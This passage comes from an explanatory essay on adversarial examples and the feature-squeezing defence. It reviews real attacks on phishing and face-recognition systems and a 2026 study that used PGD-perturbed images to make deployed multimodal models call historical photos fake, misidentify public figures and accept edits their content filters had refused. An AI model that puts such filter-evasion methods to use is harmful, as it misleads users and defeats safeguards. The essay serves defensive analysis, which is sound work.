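They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples and passed them to human analysts. (NIST's summary of the same work gives 4,600.) Most of the samples were unlike anything in the training data. They also examined 100 phishing pages that had evaded the system and found old, low-effort tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

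Other cases are consistent with this. According to NIST, in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. US prosecutors said that a man wore wigs when he verified fake driving licences through the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats, for network intrusion detectors, that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that some well-known "real-world" attacks were demonstrations by academics with no malicious purpose.

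The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful adversarial example is meant to go unnoticed and so may never reach an incident database. The phishing samples also came from cases where the system was uncertain, so they would not include attacks that made the classifier confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that real attackers may compute gradients, but that nobody can prove it yet.

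The proposed explanation is that attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing pages. Attackers also have to get past whole systems rather than single models. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the upper ones block most attacks before deep learning is involved. A spammer may also get no immediate response to learn from.

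Apruzzese and colleagues argue from this that a defence has value even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. The argument is sound in general but gives little support to feature squeezing. Squeezing is designed to undo finely tuned pixel changes, and the attackers in these cases made coarse ones. A wig, a mask or a cropped logo will survive rounding and smoothing, so the predictions should still agree and the score should stay low. Among gradient attacks on colour images, the detector does worst against FGSM, which takes the least computation and is probably the first that an attacker with little skill would try. A detector that stops only static attacks may still deter people who download a standard attack and give up when it fails, but there is no good evidence of how many do this.

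### Deployed multimodal models

Attackers' incentives may be changing, because people now ask AI systems to judge images for them. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported attacks on six commercially deployed models that take both images and text: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Some tests used related image-generating versions. A person looking at an altered image sees roughly the original, while the model responds to something else. This matters more than a wrong label from a classifier, because the user may trust the model's answer, assuming it describes the image they see.

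They made the images on publicly available image encoders with PGD, a method known for years, and had no access to the inner workings of the deployed models. Most tests allowed changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. They measured how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted:

- *Historical photographs.* They altered eight pictures of well-documented events so that models would call them fake, and asked about each picture five times. Success ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for a Gemini image model.
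- *Public figures.* With 90 altered portraits, the four models willing to name people failed to recognise the real person 84% to 96% of the time. They named the person the attacker had chosen 22% to 54% of the time.
- *Content filters.* Image-generating models accepted between 70% and 100% of requests to edit altered pictures that they had refused to edit in their original form. Two commercial image filters flagged none of the altered pictures.

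These rates depend on the size of the change. At a limit of 4/255, attacks on portraits almost never produced the chosen name. At 8/255, the noise was visible in some images. The attacks also worked less well on pictures with prominent text. Zhang and colleagues chose the source and target images by hand. But they made no special effort to hide the noise, and an attacker could privately test several versions and use the best.

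Zhang and colleagues did not test feature squeezing, but two of their observations are relevant to it. The altered images stayed effective after common kinds of degradation, and even a screenshot of one could mislead a reverse image search. Mild squeezing therefore might not restore the right answer, and the detector flags an image only if squeezing changes the answer. Feature squeezing had also missed most transferred attacks on colour images in the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues. The second observation is more encouraging for detection in general. When models were shown an original and its altered copy side by side and asked which one someone had manipulated, they picked the right one from its visible noise. But a deployed detector doesn't have the original, and an attacker who expected the check could try to make the noise less obvious.

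They wrote that adaptive attacks quickly break most proposed defences, and that the rest cover only a narrow range of attacks, need too much computation or reduce accuracy on clean images. They also doubted that blocking 95% of attempts would be enough. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who could test images privately would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries. Input checks for language models have similar weaknesses. NIST describes a chatbot that refused a forbidden request when it was worded plainly but answered a disguised version.

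Zhang and colleagues put more hope in changes to the surrounding system. If a model explains what is in an image, the user may notice that it is describing a different picture, and cryptographic signatures could tie a photograph to the camera that took it. Their study shows what an attacker could do cheaply in 2026, but they discussed real-world attacks of this kind as a future possibility, and most recorded attacks still use simpler tricks.
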